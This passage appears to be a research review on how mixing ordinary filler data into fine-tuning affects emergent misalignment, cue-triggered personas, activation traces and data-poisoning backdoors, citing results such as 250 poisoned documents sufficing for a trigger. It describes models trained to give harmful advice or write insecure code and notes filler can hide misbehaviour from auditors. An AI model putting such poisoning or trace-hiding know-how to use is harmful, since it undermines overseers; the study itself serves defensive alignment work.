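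In a small experiment, fine-tuning and the system prompt both influenced a model's behavior. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept every harmful request. A system prompt telling the trained model to refuse such requests lowered its acceptance rate only to 26%, while the untuned model accepted none.

To measure the distance of a system prompt from the default, Zhao and colleagues gave the model 10,000 web texts under that prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. They did the same with no system prompt and compared the two averages:

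distance = 1 − cos(average with the system prompt, average without it)

They averaged this distance over a band of middle layers. They then fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, confirming a user's wrong answer, writing code that passes only the visible tests, and reasoning briefly. For each model, they calculated narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

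Distance and narrowness had an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat distance as a guide to which of two contexts will spread a behaviour further, not as a predictor of the actual rate.

A fine-tuned behavior can be far more common under the training prompt than under others. After training on goblin answers under three of the system prompts, models mentioned goblins in 64% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the same data under "You are a helpful assistant", the rates were 56% and 39%. Predicting both outcomes therefore requires knowing the context as well as the number of examples.

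### Replay as filler

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy called replay, which closely resembles the filler in the biographical mixture. They collected answers the untuned model gave without a system prompt and trained on them alongside the task data, which used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The table shows how often each behaviour appeared.

| Model | Behaviour | Training prompt, no replay | Other prompts, no replay | Training prompt, replay | Other prompts, replay |
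|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Test exploits | 69.0% | 69.5% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Test exploits | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Replay sharply reduced the behaviour under other prompts but hardly weakened it under the training prompt, where three of the four rates rose. The goblin rows are the closer parallel to innocuous data, although every goblin answer openly displays the behaviour and no single biographical answer displays the whole persona. Just one generic sentence in the system prompt was enough for the model to separate the two kinds of data, and sources in a real training mixture often differ by at least that much.

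Without ordinary examples mixed in, a cue does far less to confine the persona to prompts that contain it. One test of this used openly harmful data, so it is only a proxy for the innocuous case. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a meaningless session number as the system prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 57% of the time with the number and 49% of the time under other prompts. When they added a penalty for departing from the untuned model's answers when there was no system prompt, the rates were 69% and 3%. Similarly, in the biographical data, the formatted answers alone produced a persona on every kind of prompt, and the persona became tied to the format only when ordinary answers were added.

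Teaching a model to mention goblins without a system prompt made behaviors it learned later spread more widely, even those unrelated to goblins. When the later behavior was sycophancy, narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Training on the same amount of biographical facts might therefore have broader effects in a model that a developer has already fine-tuned for something else.

The Persona Hierarchy Model has not been tested directly on the biographical mixture. Zhao and colleagues studied only fixed system prompts, whereas the formatting instruction is part of the user's question, and its distance from the default persona is unmeasured. If the default persona influences every context, untagged reminders of the ordinary assistant should lower the tagged rate at least slightly, but it rose from 60% to 72%. This conflicts only weakly with the theory, because the rise may be noise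 and the theory concerns changes to the weights, not examples in a prompt.

Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test question and the training data, which helps to predict which prompts will show a behaviour. Distance from the default persona instead helps to predict how widely the behaviour spreads. For the 90 facts, both distances could be calculated before any fine-tuning.

### When filler creates the persona

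Ordinary filler confined the biographical persona, but in the bird experiments by Clarke and colleagues, similar filler brought out a persona that barely appeared without it. They explain this with a regression model that has two features, the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael). The old-name examples always contain both, so they don't determine which feature the old-fashioned answers depend on. Because the task is more prominent, training mostly attaches the 19th-century style to it, and a general question from Michael doesn't bring out the style. Filler that contains the task without the style shifts the association to the name.

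The expected strength of the trait on general prompts with the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of pattern-bearing examples, n꜀ is the number of filler examples, and q is the filler's similarity to the pattern-bearing examples, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to changing the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 pattern-bearing examples give a strength of 3% without filler. Adding 100,000 closely matched filler examples raises it to 76%, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

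The bird results follow this pattern. Filler with modern names for the same species strengthened the persona most, filler with names of other species had less effect, and general instructions had none. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual optimizer, the persona still appeared but no longer depended on the name.

The formula doesn't describe the biographical data, where the examples with the pattern work without filler. With the same constants, it would limit 90 examples to a strength of 6%, however much filler is added. The difference is probably that GPT-4.1 readily links the facts to a person, and that questions about identity resemble the training questions. The filler then only has to restrict a persona that already exists. In the small models trained on birds, the filler first has to make the model link the old-fashioned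 style to the name.

### Mixing without a cue

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes mixing two kinds of data with no added tag or trigger to separate them. Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat wrote two sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, one leaning left and one leaning right. The answers are dry, factually defensible and free of other political topics, but each one shows its slant, so these examples fall between biographical trivia and an open display of the persona.

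After four epochs on either the left-leaning or the right-leaning set, GPT-4.1 also moved in that direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On the judge model's scale, the average shift outside economics was +0.17 for the left-leaning data and −0.19 for the right-leaning data. The researchers then retrained both models with an equal amount of generic assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten subject categories. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant in only two.

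The decline more likely came from the generic data holding the model closer to its usual behaviour, as replay does, than from a shortage of examples. In the same paper, 62 practical business questions produced a shift 73% to 78% as large as the 200 economics questions did, and 50 answers on workplace policy produced one about 90% as large. If all 200 economics answers stayed in the mixture, the model still saw each one four times.

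The right-leaning shift started out slightly larger, so the size of the original shift did not predict how much of it would survive. Mixing may have reduced the right-leaning shift more because language models tend to lean left by default, so generic assistant answers may be weak evidence against a right-leaning speaker. Another possible reason is that part of the right-leaning shift came from economics writing in general, since a control dataset of balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Generic data that counteracted this part would reduce the right-leaning shift more than the left-leaning one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

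Style probably affects realistic mixtures too. The shift was weaker when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a typical chatbot tone without changing the content. Innocuous examples in ordinary post-training data often have that tone already, so a persona might be weaker even before dilution. A 50% share is also very high for such data, and the result doesn't show what would happen at 5% or 1%.

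### The missing dilution experiment

None of these experiments varies the share of innocuous examples that have no added cue. Clarke and colleagues tested many shares, but every old bird name in their data is marked by an added cue, the name Michael. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on each of their natural-looking datasets by itself. A useful experiment would mix the 90 untagged biographical facts with different amounts of filler while keeping the number of exposures to each fact and the number of training steps constant.

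To keep the number of exposures to the facts and the number of training steps constant, the batch size has to grow in inverse proportion to the facts' share of the data. In the design below, every dataset contains the same 90 facts, and each run lasts seven epochs with one fact in every batch. Each run therefore has 630 exposures and 630 steps.

| Share of facts | Filler examples | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
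| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 90 | 2 |
| 10% | 810 | 10 |
| 2.9% | 2,970 | 34 |
| 1% | 8,910 | 100 |

With larger batches, filler can account for more of each update, although AdamW's rescaling means the update doesn't simply shrink as the batch grows. A second series should therefore keep the batch size at 14 and let the number of steps rise, as in the published mixture. If the persona fades in both series, the falling share of persona examples is a likely cause. If it fades only in the second, the longer training is a more likely explanation.

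Even without the tag, the topic of the questions remains a cue, since questions about birthplaces and favourite composers look nothing like school mathematics. The filler should therefore include everyday conversations with some personal questions, but the model's own answers to those questions would be counter-examples. Running the series with and without these personal questions would separate the effect of neutral filler from that of direct contradiction, and would also be the training test that Berczi and colleagues proposed. The control would be ninety answers that fit no particular person, mixed in at the same proportions.

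Llama 3.3 70B would be a sensible choice because it readily takes on the Hitler persona from facts in a prompt, and its open weights let researchers control the batches and the optimizer. Using five random seeds for each share in both series would take 50 runs, not counting controls. The largest run would process only 63,000 examples, including repeats.

The datasets from Ye and colleagues would make a harder follow-up test because their examples look like ordinary post-training data and give the model fewer superficial cues. Only the datasets with the strongest effects would be suitable, since noise would hide any decline in a weak effect.

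If the facts act only as evidence and the filler is neutral, the persona rate should be the same whatever share of the data the facts make up. The optimisation account predicts that the rate on everyday questions will fall as that share falls, while the rate on personal questions will persist at lower shares. The Persona Hierarchy Model suggests the same pattern if the filler consists of the model's own answers. If both rates fall together, researchers could check whether the model still reproduces the 90 trained answers. This would show whether it learned the facts without adopting the persona or failed to learn the facts.

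## Mixing experiments with openly harmful data

Several groups have fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice mixed with ordinary examples in different proportions. Comparable experiments are missing for innocuous personas, so these results are only a proxy for innocuous data. In most of these experiments, a modest amount of ordinary data nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but much of the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the harmful examples.

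### Thresholds on ordinary prompts

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the fraction of bad answers. One series mixed insecure code with secure code, and the other mixed subtly incorrect health advice with correct advice. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 44 unrelated questions, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

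Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, and even then it was mild. The datasets were all the same size, so these thresholds also correspond to 1,500 and 4,500 harmful examples, and the experiments can't show whether the count or the share matters. The difference between the thresholds may have little to do with the domains themselves. A weaker effect takes more harmful data to detect, and insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice even when no harmless data was mixed in. Wang and colleagues attribute that weaker effect mainly to how they generated the data.

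Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with general chat instead, using user requests from a public Anthropic dataset and answers from GPT-4.1. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, with at least three random seeds for each. On eight standard questions with no system prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, so a 10% share of chat was evidently enough to suppress nearly all of the effect.

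Wang and colleagues found misalignment with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none with 90%. Differences between the judges can't easily explain this difference, because Wang's judge was stricter and should have produced lower rates. A more likely reason is that Wang's filler was secure code answering the same kind of request as the insecure code, whereas Dubiński's was chat that looked nothing like the insecure code.

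### Misalignment behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues also tested their models on the same questions while using a system prompt to request every answer as a Python string in a code template.

| Share of insecure code | Model | No system prompt | Code-like system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
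| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When the share of insecure code rises from 20% to 90%, the log-odds of a misaligned answer under the code-like prompt rise by only 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for GPT-4.1. Most of the increase must therefore happen below a 20% share, and some misalignment was already present at 5%. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data would give a developer very little protection on code-like prompts.

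Not every question followed the average. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often at an intermediate share of harmful data and less often at higher shares. The confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, even with six models at each of three shares. Choosing those two points after seeing the curve somewhat overstates the difference, but the result is still a good reason not to draw a dose curve from one question.

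The cue doesn't have to match the training data exactly. Other kinds of code templates also brought out misalignment in GPT-4o, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner". Many users write something like that, so a conditional shift can affect many ordinary conversations.

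In another experiment, both the harmful and harmless examples were recipes. Dishes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other dishes were safe. After training on a dataset with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of questions about guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to matched questions without the sea theme.

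If each figure comes from about 100 answers, only the fishing-trip difference is clear on its own. Even if the sea theme had no effect, four misaligned answers would all come from the same version of a question about 12% of the time. The average over all eight questions is stronger evidence, because sea-related versions drew more misaligned answers at every share of poisoned recipes tested, from 10% to 30%. Dubiński and colleagues summarize the rate on ordinary questions as zero throughout, but their detailed results show GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several ordinary questions with only 10% poisoned recipes.

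### How much filler is enough

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studied a safeguard in which a company mixes ordinary requests with helpful answers into customers' fine-tuning data. The researchers tested additions of between 1% and 50% to a set of 5,400 harmful examples. Their main comparison used 5%, or about 270 ordinary examples, so harmful data still made up 95% of the total. The table gives misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

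| Harmful data | Unrelated questions, no filler | Unrelated questions, 5% filler | Training domain, no filler | Training domain, 5% filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |

The filler removed between 78% and 95% of the misalignment on unrelated questions but had almost no effect in the training domain. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Adding more filler reduced misalignment further but made the answers less coherent. The answers stayed more coherent when the model had written the filler answers itself.

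Some filler also works better than other filler. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by comparing its loss under models that were already misaligned with its loss under the aligned model:

score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is the average negative log-probability of each token in the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. The numerator is a log-likelihood ratio per token, so it measures the same thing as the evidence against a persona in the additive theory. The added examples were the highest-scoring ones, excluding refusals, which had made the models less coherent. With the same 5% addition, misalignment after fine-tuning on legal advice fell to 0.8% instead of 2.3%, and after fine-tuning on medical advice to 1.5% instead of 4.4%. The share and training length were the same, so the difference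 came from the content of the added examples.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, used the same model and advice datasets in two mixtures, one with 5,400 harmful examples and 1,080 ordinary ones, and the other with 600 harmful examples and 5,400 ordinary conversations. They tested each model on unrelated questions, with and without a sentence describing a user's situation related to the training domain, such as a legal problem.

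| Harmful share | Test | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | No cue | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 83% | Domain cue | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 10% | No cue | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | Domain cue | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22.0% |

For security and legal advice, cutting the harmful share to about an eighth barely changed the rate without a cue. Once a mixture contains some suitable filler, that rate is a very poor measure of how much harmful data the mixture contains. The rate with a cue fell in all three domains, so it is more informative. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the harmful share, because the filler came from different sources and the number of harmful examples changed along with their share.

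### Why chat filler works so well

One explanation is that the model can easily tell chat from harmful data, so it learns a separate behaviour for each. That would explain the disagreement about code, where the 10% of chat in Dubiński's mixture reduced misalignment more than the 25% of secure code in Wang's. Secure and insecure code answer the same kind of request, so they are harder to tell apart. Kaczér and colleagues likewise observe that their general filler worked better than the filler from the training domain in Wang's experiments. The recipe results also fit this explanation, because the poisoned recipes differed from the safe ones only in the type of dish, and GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment on ordinary questions.

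All of these results also fit a simpler explanation, that filler reduces the persona shift on prompts that resemble it. The test questions resemble the chat filler but not the secure code.

Mai and Kaczér's main experiment helps to separate the two ideas. They replaced half of the 1,080 filler examples with copies of the other half and attached a sentence from a harmful training prompt to each copy. A request for a poem, for instance, might now follow a remark about a dispute with a landlord. The answer stayed the same. They also tried plain copies and copies with sentences from everyday chat. Misalignment under the domain cue came to:

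| Filler | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half copies with a training sentence | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Mai and Kaczér describe the cued misalignment as a spurious correlation. In the original mixture, security problems or medical complaints appear only alongside bad answers, so the model connects the topic itself with misbehaviour. Copies with a training sentence break that connection. The model still gave bad advice in the training domain about as often as before, because requests for advice in that domain still came only with bad answers.

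The everyday sentences are better evidence of why filler works. They have nothing to do with security, law or medicine, so the topic still separated harmful examples from harmless ones. If the model needed only a way to tell the two apart, it could have stayed misaligned under the cue, but cued misalignment fell by more than 60% in every domain. The copies did have the same structure as the test prompts, a remark about the user's life followed by an unrelated request. The same kind of remark had little effect as a cue in the security and legal models, so the remark alone did not trigger the misalignment. Resemblance to the test prompts therefore seems to explain more of filler's effect than separability does.

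A cleaner test would use filler that is easy to recognize but unlike any test question, such as chess moves. If separability is enough, this filler should make the model behave normally on ordinary questions. If filler protects only similar prompts, the model should still give misaligned answers to those questions.

The choice of test prompts may also explain why studies disagree about filler. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines this disagreement in two Qwen2.5 models and finds that no single property of the filler accounts for it. Much of it comes from the length of the test prompts, because longer prompts substantially change the measured misalignment. Filler may reduce misalignment more on short questions than on long ones, but that would need a direct test. A particular region of the model's activations also predicted whether a set of filler would work, and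 rewriting harmless data to fall in that region reduced misalignment.

### Distance from the training prompts

Misalignment also weakens as prompts get less similar to the training prompts when the training data contains no filler. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets, in 12 model-dataset combinations, and tested them on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured the cosine distance between its activation in the untuned model and the average activation for the training prompts.

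The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. For the untuned models it was only −0.07, which rules out the explanation that nearby prompts lead any model to give harmful answers. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the best-performing layer for each model. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for harmful answers.

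Mai and Kaczér's results suggest that filler makes this decline steeper. The next table shows how much their 1,080 ordinary examples changed the log-odds of a misaligned answer, compared with training on the 5,400 harmful examples alone.

| Test prompts | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | −3.4 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Unrelated questions with a domain cue | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
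| Requests in the training domain | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Filler reduced misalignment most on the prompts least like the harmful data and did not reduce it on the most similar ones. The middle row is less certain than the others because, without filler, about 40% of the cued answers were incoherent, and excluding them raised the misalignment rate.

Distance is much less useful for predicting the effect of exact wording. Li and colleagues paraphrased questions or added random tokens to the end, and the harmfulness of the answers changed considerably. Across these variations, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction in activation space fitted to the models' harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but it requires a model that has already gone through the harmful training. A developer could use distance beforehand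 to decide which kinds of prompts to test, but would still have to try many phrasings of each.

### Traces in the activations

Filler can hide a shift in behaviour while leaving signs of it inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

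In the mixtures, the feature became substantially more active when 5% of the code or health advice was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. An S-shaped dose curve would produce this pattern. Alternatively, the models may have been misaligned on untested prompts, since the test questions included no cue from the training data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that filler can remove the traces fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations too. They compared fine-tuned and untuned models on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see these differences and ask each model a few questions identified the broad topic for 91% of 33 models.

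They then trained three small models on 40,000 documents that taught false facts, and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the topic. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces at the smallest addition but also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept most of what they had learned.

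These findings seem to conflict, since Wang's trace was visible with 95% correct data and Minder's largely disappeared with 50% filler or less, but the two groups tested on different kinds of text. Minder and colleagues used web text as filler and then searched for traces in web text, so the filler covered their test prompts. Wang and colleagues measured their feature on questions chosen to invite misalignment, which looked quite different from their filler. Finding no trace in neutral text is therefore weak evidence that a model has no conditional persona. An auditor would have a better chance of finding one by using prompts that resemble different parts of the training data.

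### Mixing and a lower learning rate

A developer could also weaken a persona by lowering the learning rate, but this probably has a different effect from adding filler. Ordinary changes to the training settings tend to move a model along one line that relates its behaviour inside and outside the training domain, while filler moves it off that line. With security advice, Mai and Kaczér's filler cut misalignment on unrelated questions from 36% to 1.9%, while misalignment in the training domain went from 91% to 94%. If the line had a slope of 0.6 on the probit scale, a learning rate low enough to produce the same drop on unrelated questions would also cut misalignment in the training domain to about 7%.

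A lower learning rate weakens the effect of every example, whereas filler mainly reduces misbehaviour that has spread to prompts like the filler. Filler can therefore protect ordinary conversations while the harmful examples continue to strengthen the behaviour in their own context.

Rates above 90% in the training domain are near their ceiling, which could conceal a real decline. The results from Kaczér and colleagues largely answer this concern, because their rates in the training domain were between 17% and 52%, well below any ceiling, and the filler barely changed them.

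They also tested a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the fine-tuning data, which is closer to weakening training overall. It reduced misalignment on unrelated questions to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but it also reduced misalignment in the training domain by 31% to 62%. No experiment has compared filler with a lower learning rate on the same data. If the inference is right, a model diluted with filler will be more misaligned when given a cue than a lightly trained model that does equally well on ordinary questions.

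### Correction after training

Instead of mixing, a developer can train on harmless data afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after training it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They needed only 35 steps with a batch size of 4, or about 140 examples, though they also report the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

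Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 chat examples for the same purpose. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but under the code-like system prompt 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0% for the untuned model. That is about ten answers out of 2,400 if all three training runs contributed equally. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment under the same prompt after about 43,000 chat examples.

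The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues did not test their corrected models with a code-like cue. They found that the model corrected with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. The unrelated health data evidently suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

The 0.41% is also far below the rate for a mixture. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of a mixture. Later training on chat removed nearly all of the cued misalignment, probably because there were no more harmful examples to reinforce it. In a mixture, those examples keep appearing until the end of training. The comparison is rough because the two designs used different amounts of chat, but it suggests that the order of the data matters as well as the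 share of harmful examples. It also supports Wang and colleagues' advice to check data most carefully near the end of training.

### What should carry over to innocuous data

The split between ordinary and cued prompts is the result most likely to hold for innocuous data. The explanation doesn't depend on the examples being harmful, and the same split already appears with 90 biographical answers mixed among 3,000 others. Filler that resembles everyday conversation should therefore also keep an innocuous persona from appearing in everyday conversation.

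Experiments on unpopular tastes give this some support. Each example expresses a harmless preference, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on them can cause broad misalignment. Li and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-32B, this data moved the model's activations in nearly the same direction as bad medical advice did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80, so filler that counteracts one change could plausibly counteract the other. The similarity fell to −0.12 when the researchers rewrote the tastes as code, so even this connection depends on the format.

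*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests different shares of filler in the same kind of data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, with either ordinary instructions or a model's reports about itself making up 1% to 33% of the data. The self-reports reduced misalignment more. If filler works best on prompts similar to it, self-reports might be especially good at suppressing a false identity, since they cover questions about who the model is. The comparison used only the default system prompt, so it doesn't show whether either kind of filler would stop a cue from triggering a persona.

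The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to innocuous data. When 5% of a 6,000-example dataset is insecure code, the model still sees 300 complete examples of the fault, whereas each biographical answer is only one clue to a person's identity. If a developer replaces most of the 90 answers with filler, the persona could disappear abruptly once too few clues remain to identify anyone. Adding filler while keeping all 90 answers would avoid that problem, so the effects of the two ways of diluting may differ more for innocuous data than for harmful data.

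Ordinary filler may also be less effective against an innocuous persona. A careful medical answer directly contradicts the persona of a reckless adviser, but it reveals little about where the speaker was born. To measure this difference, a researcher could fine-tune a model on the 90 answers and calculate how much less probable each filler example becomes, which is the score Kaczér and colleagues use to select filler. Scores near zero would suggest that a 5% addition is too small, although in replay experiments a model's own neutral answers can suppress a harmless quirk such as mentioning goblins.

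Correcting the model later is similarly difficult. Secure code is a natural remedy for insecure code, and a developer can produce it without knowing anything about personas. The equivalent for the biography would be ordinary assistant answers to the same personal questions, but a developer who hadn't noticed the pattern would be unlikely to think of writing them. General chat might work instead, but the code experiments suggest that removing the persona from cued prompts would take far more examples than removing it from ordinary ones.

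Monitoring the toxic persona feature would be a poor way to detect a model that writes like a 19th-century naturalist. Wang and colleagues also tried a more general method that doesn't require knowing the persona in advance. They ranked features by how much their activity on the fine-tuning data increased after training, and the top 100 included the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones. For an innocuous dataset, a reviewer could check such a list for features linked to a period, a person or an ideology, even if the model's answers to ordinary test questions all looked normal.

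## Large training mixtures: poisoning experiments and released models

AI companies train on datasets far larger than 3,090 examples. A few hundred examples that suggest a persona should have no effect in so much data if the persona's strength depends on their share of the dataset, but they could matter in a dataset of any size if it depends on their count.

Poisoning experiments provide the clearest evidence at this scale, and they suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. But these experiments train a model to give a fixed response to a trigger phrase, so they are only a proxy for cases where a model infers a persona from harmless examples. Reports on released models are closer to those cases but contain very little information about how much of the relevant data the models were trained on.

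### 250 documents among billions of tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

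The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. For the smallest model, 100 documents made up about 0.0014%, more than eight times the share that was enough for the attack to work on the largest model. So share alone can't explain which attacks worked.

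The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents required may still grow somewhat with the amount of training text. It was between 100 and 250, while the training text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the number grows as a power of the amount of text, the exponent is at most about 0.24, so ten times as much text would require at most 75% more poisoned documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues note, and this could hide an effect of dilution when models of different sizes are compared. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, but that varies the amount only fourfold at each size.

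In a second experiment, the researchers used only one model, the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and resumed its pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through. The new trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% over a fixed 300 steps, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

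The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and repeated some of the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo. They mixed the poisoned examples with different amounts of harmless instruction data. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack worked, and the amount of harmless data had little effect. These runs normally used one epoch, a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and other settings might require a different number of poisoned examples.

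The fine-tuning data also contained harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, always in equal number to the poisoned examples. The poison was diluted only with harmless data, which does not show how to answer a harmful request. Similarly, in mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, general filler barely changed misbehaviour in the training domain. Adding many more refusals would be a harder test of whether the number of poisoned examples required stays constant.

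### Spacing and later training

The arrangement of the poison had some effect, though less than the amount. In the Pythia experiments, the researchers varied the fraction of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches occurred. When they packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would make a few dense batches an inefficient way to teach the behaviour.

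This seems to conflict with the number-list experiments by Clarke and colleagues, where larger batches helped because each contained more marked lists. But those batches averaged about one marked list or fewer, while poisoned Pythia batches were 10% to 50% poison. Extra examples may help when a batch has almost none and add little when it already has many.

Souly and colleagues weakened the attack by continuing to train on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, during which the rate of switching to German slowly fell from nearly 100%. The rate fell at different speeds for three arrangements of the poison that had started with almost the same success rate, so the success rate just after poisoning isn't enough to predict how well a behaviour will survive. One arrangement lost its effect faster than another at first but had the higher rate after 3,000 steps. With so few arrangements, the researchers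 drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

### When count matters and when share does

A simple model shows how filler could have almost no effect on a trigger and still erase a persona. Let w be the strength of a learned behaviour and η the learning rate. Suppose that each pattern-bearing example adds ηg to w, and that each filler example removes a small fraction, ηλ, of whatever strength has built up. If a dataset contains N examples and a small share s of them carry the pattern, evenly mixed, the final strength is approximately:

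w = (s·g/λ) × (1 − e^(−ηλN))

If filler hardly opposes the behaviour, so that ηλN is much less than 1, this reduces to:

w ≈ η·g·s·N

Since s·N is the count, the share no longer matters by itself, and doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the count. If filler opposes the behaviour strongly, so that ηλN is much greater than 1, the formula reduces to:

w ≈ s·g/λ

Now the result depends only on the share, not on the count or the learning rate. The next table illustrates this with 90 pattern-bearing examples, each adding one unit of strength.

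| Total examples | Share | Strength if each filler example removes 0.00001% | Strength if each filler example removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 78 |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 90 | 29 |
| 300,000 | 0.03% | 89 | 3 |

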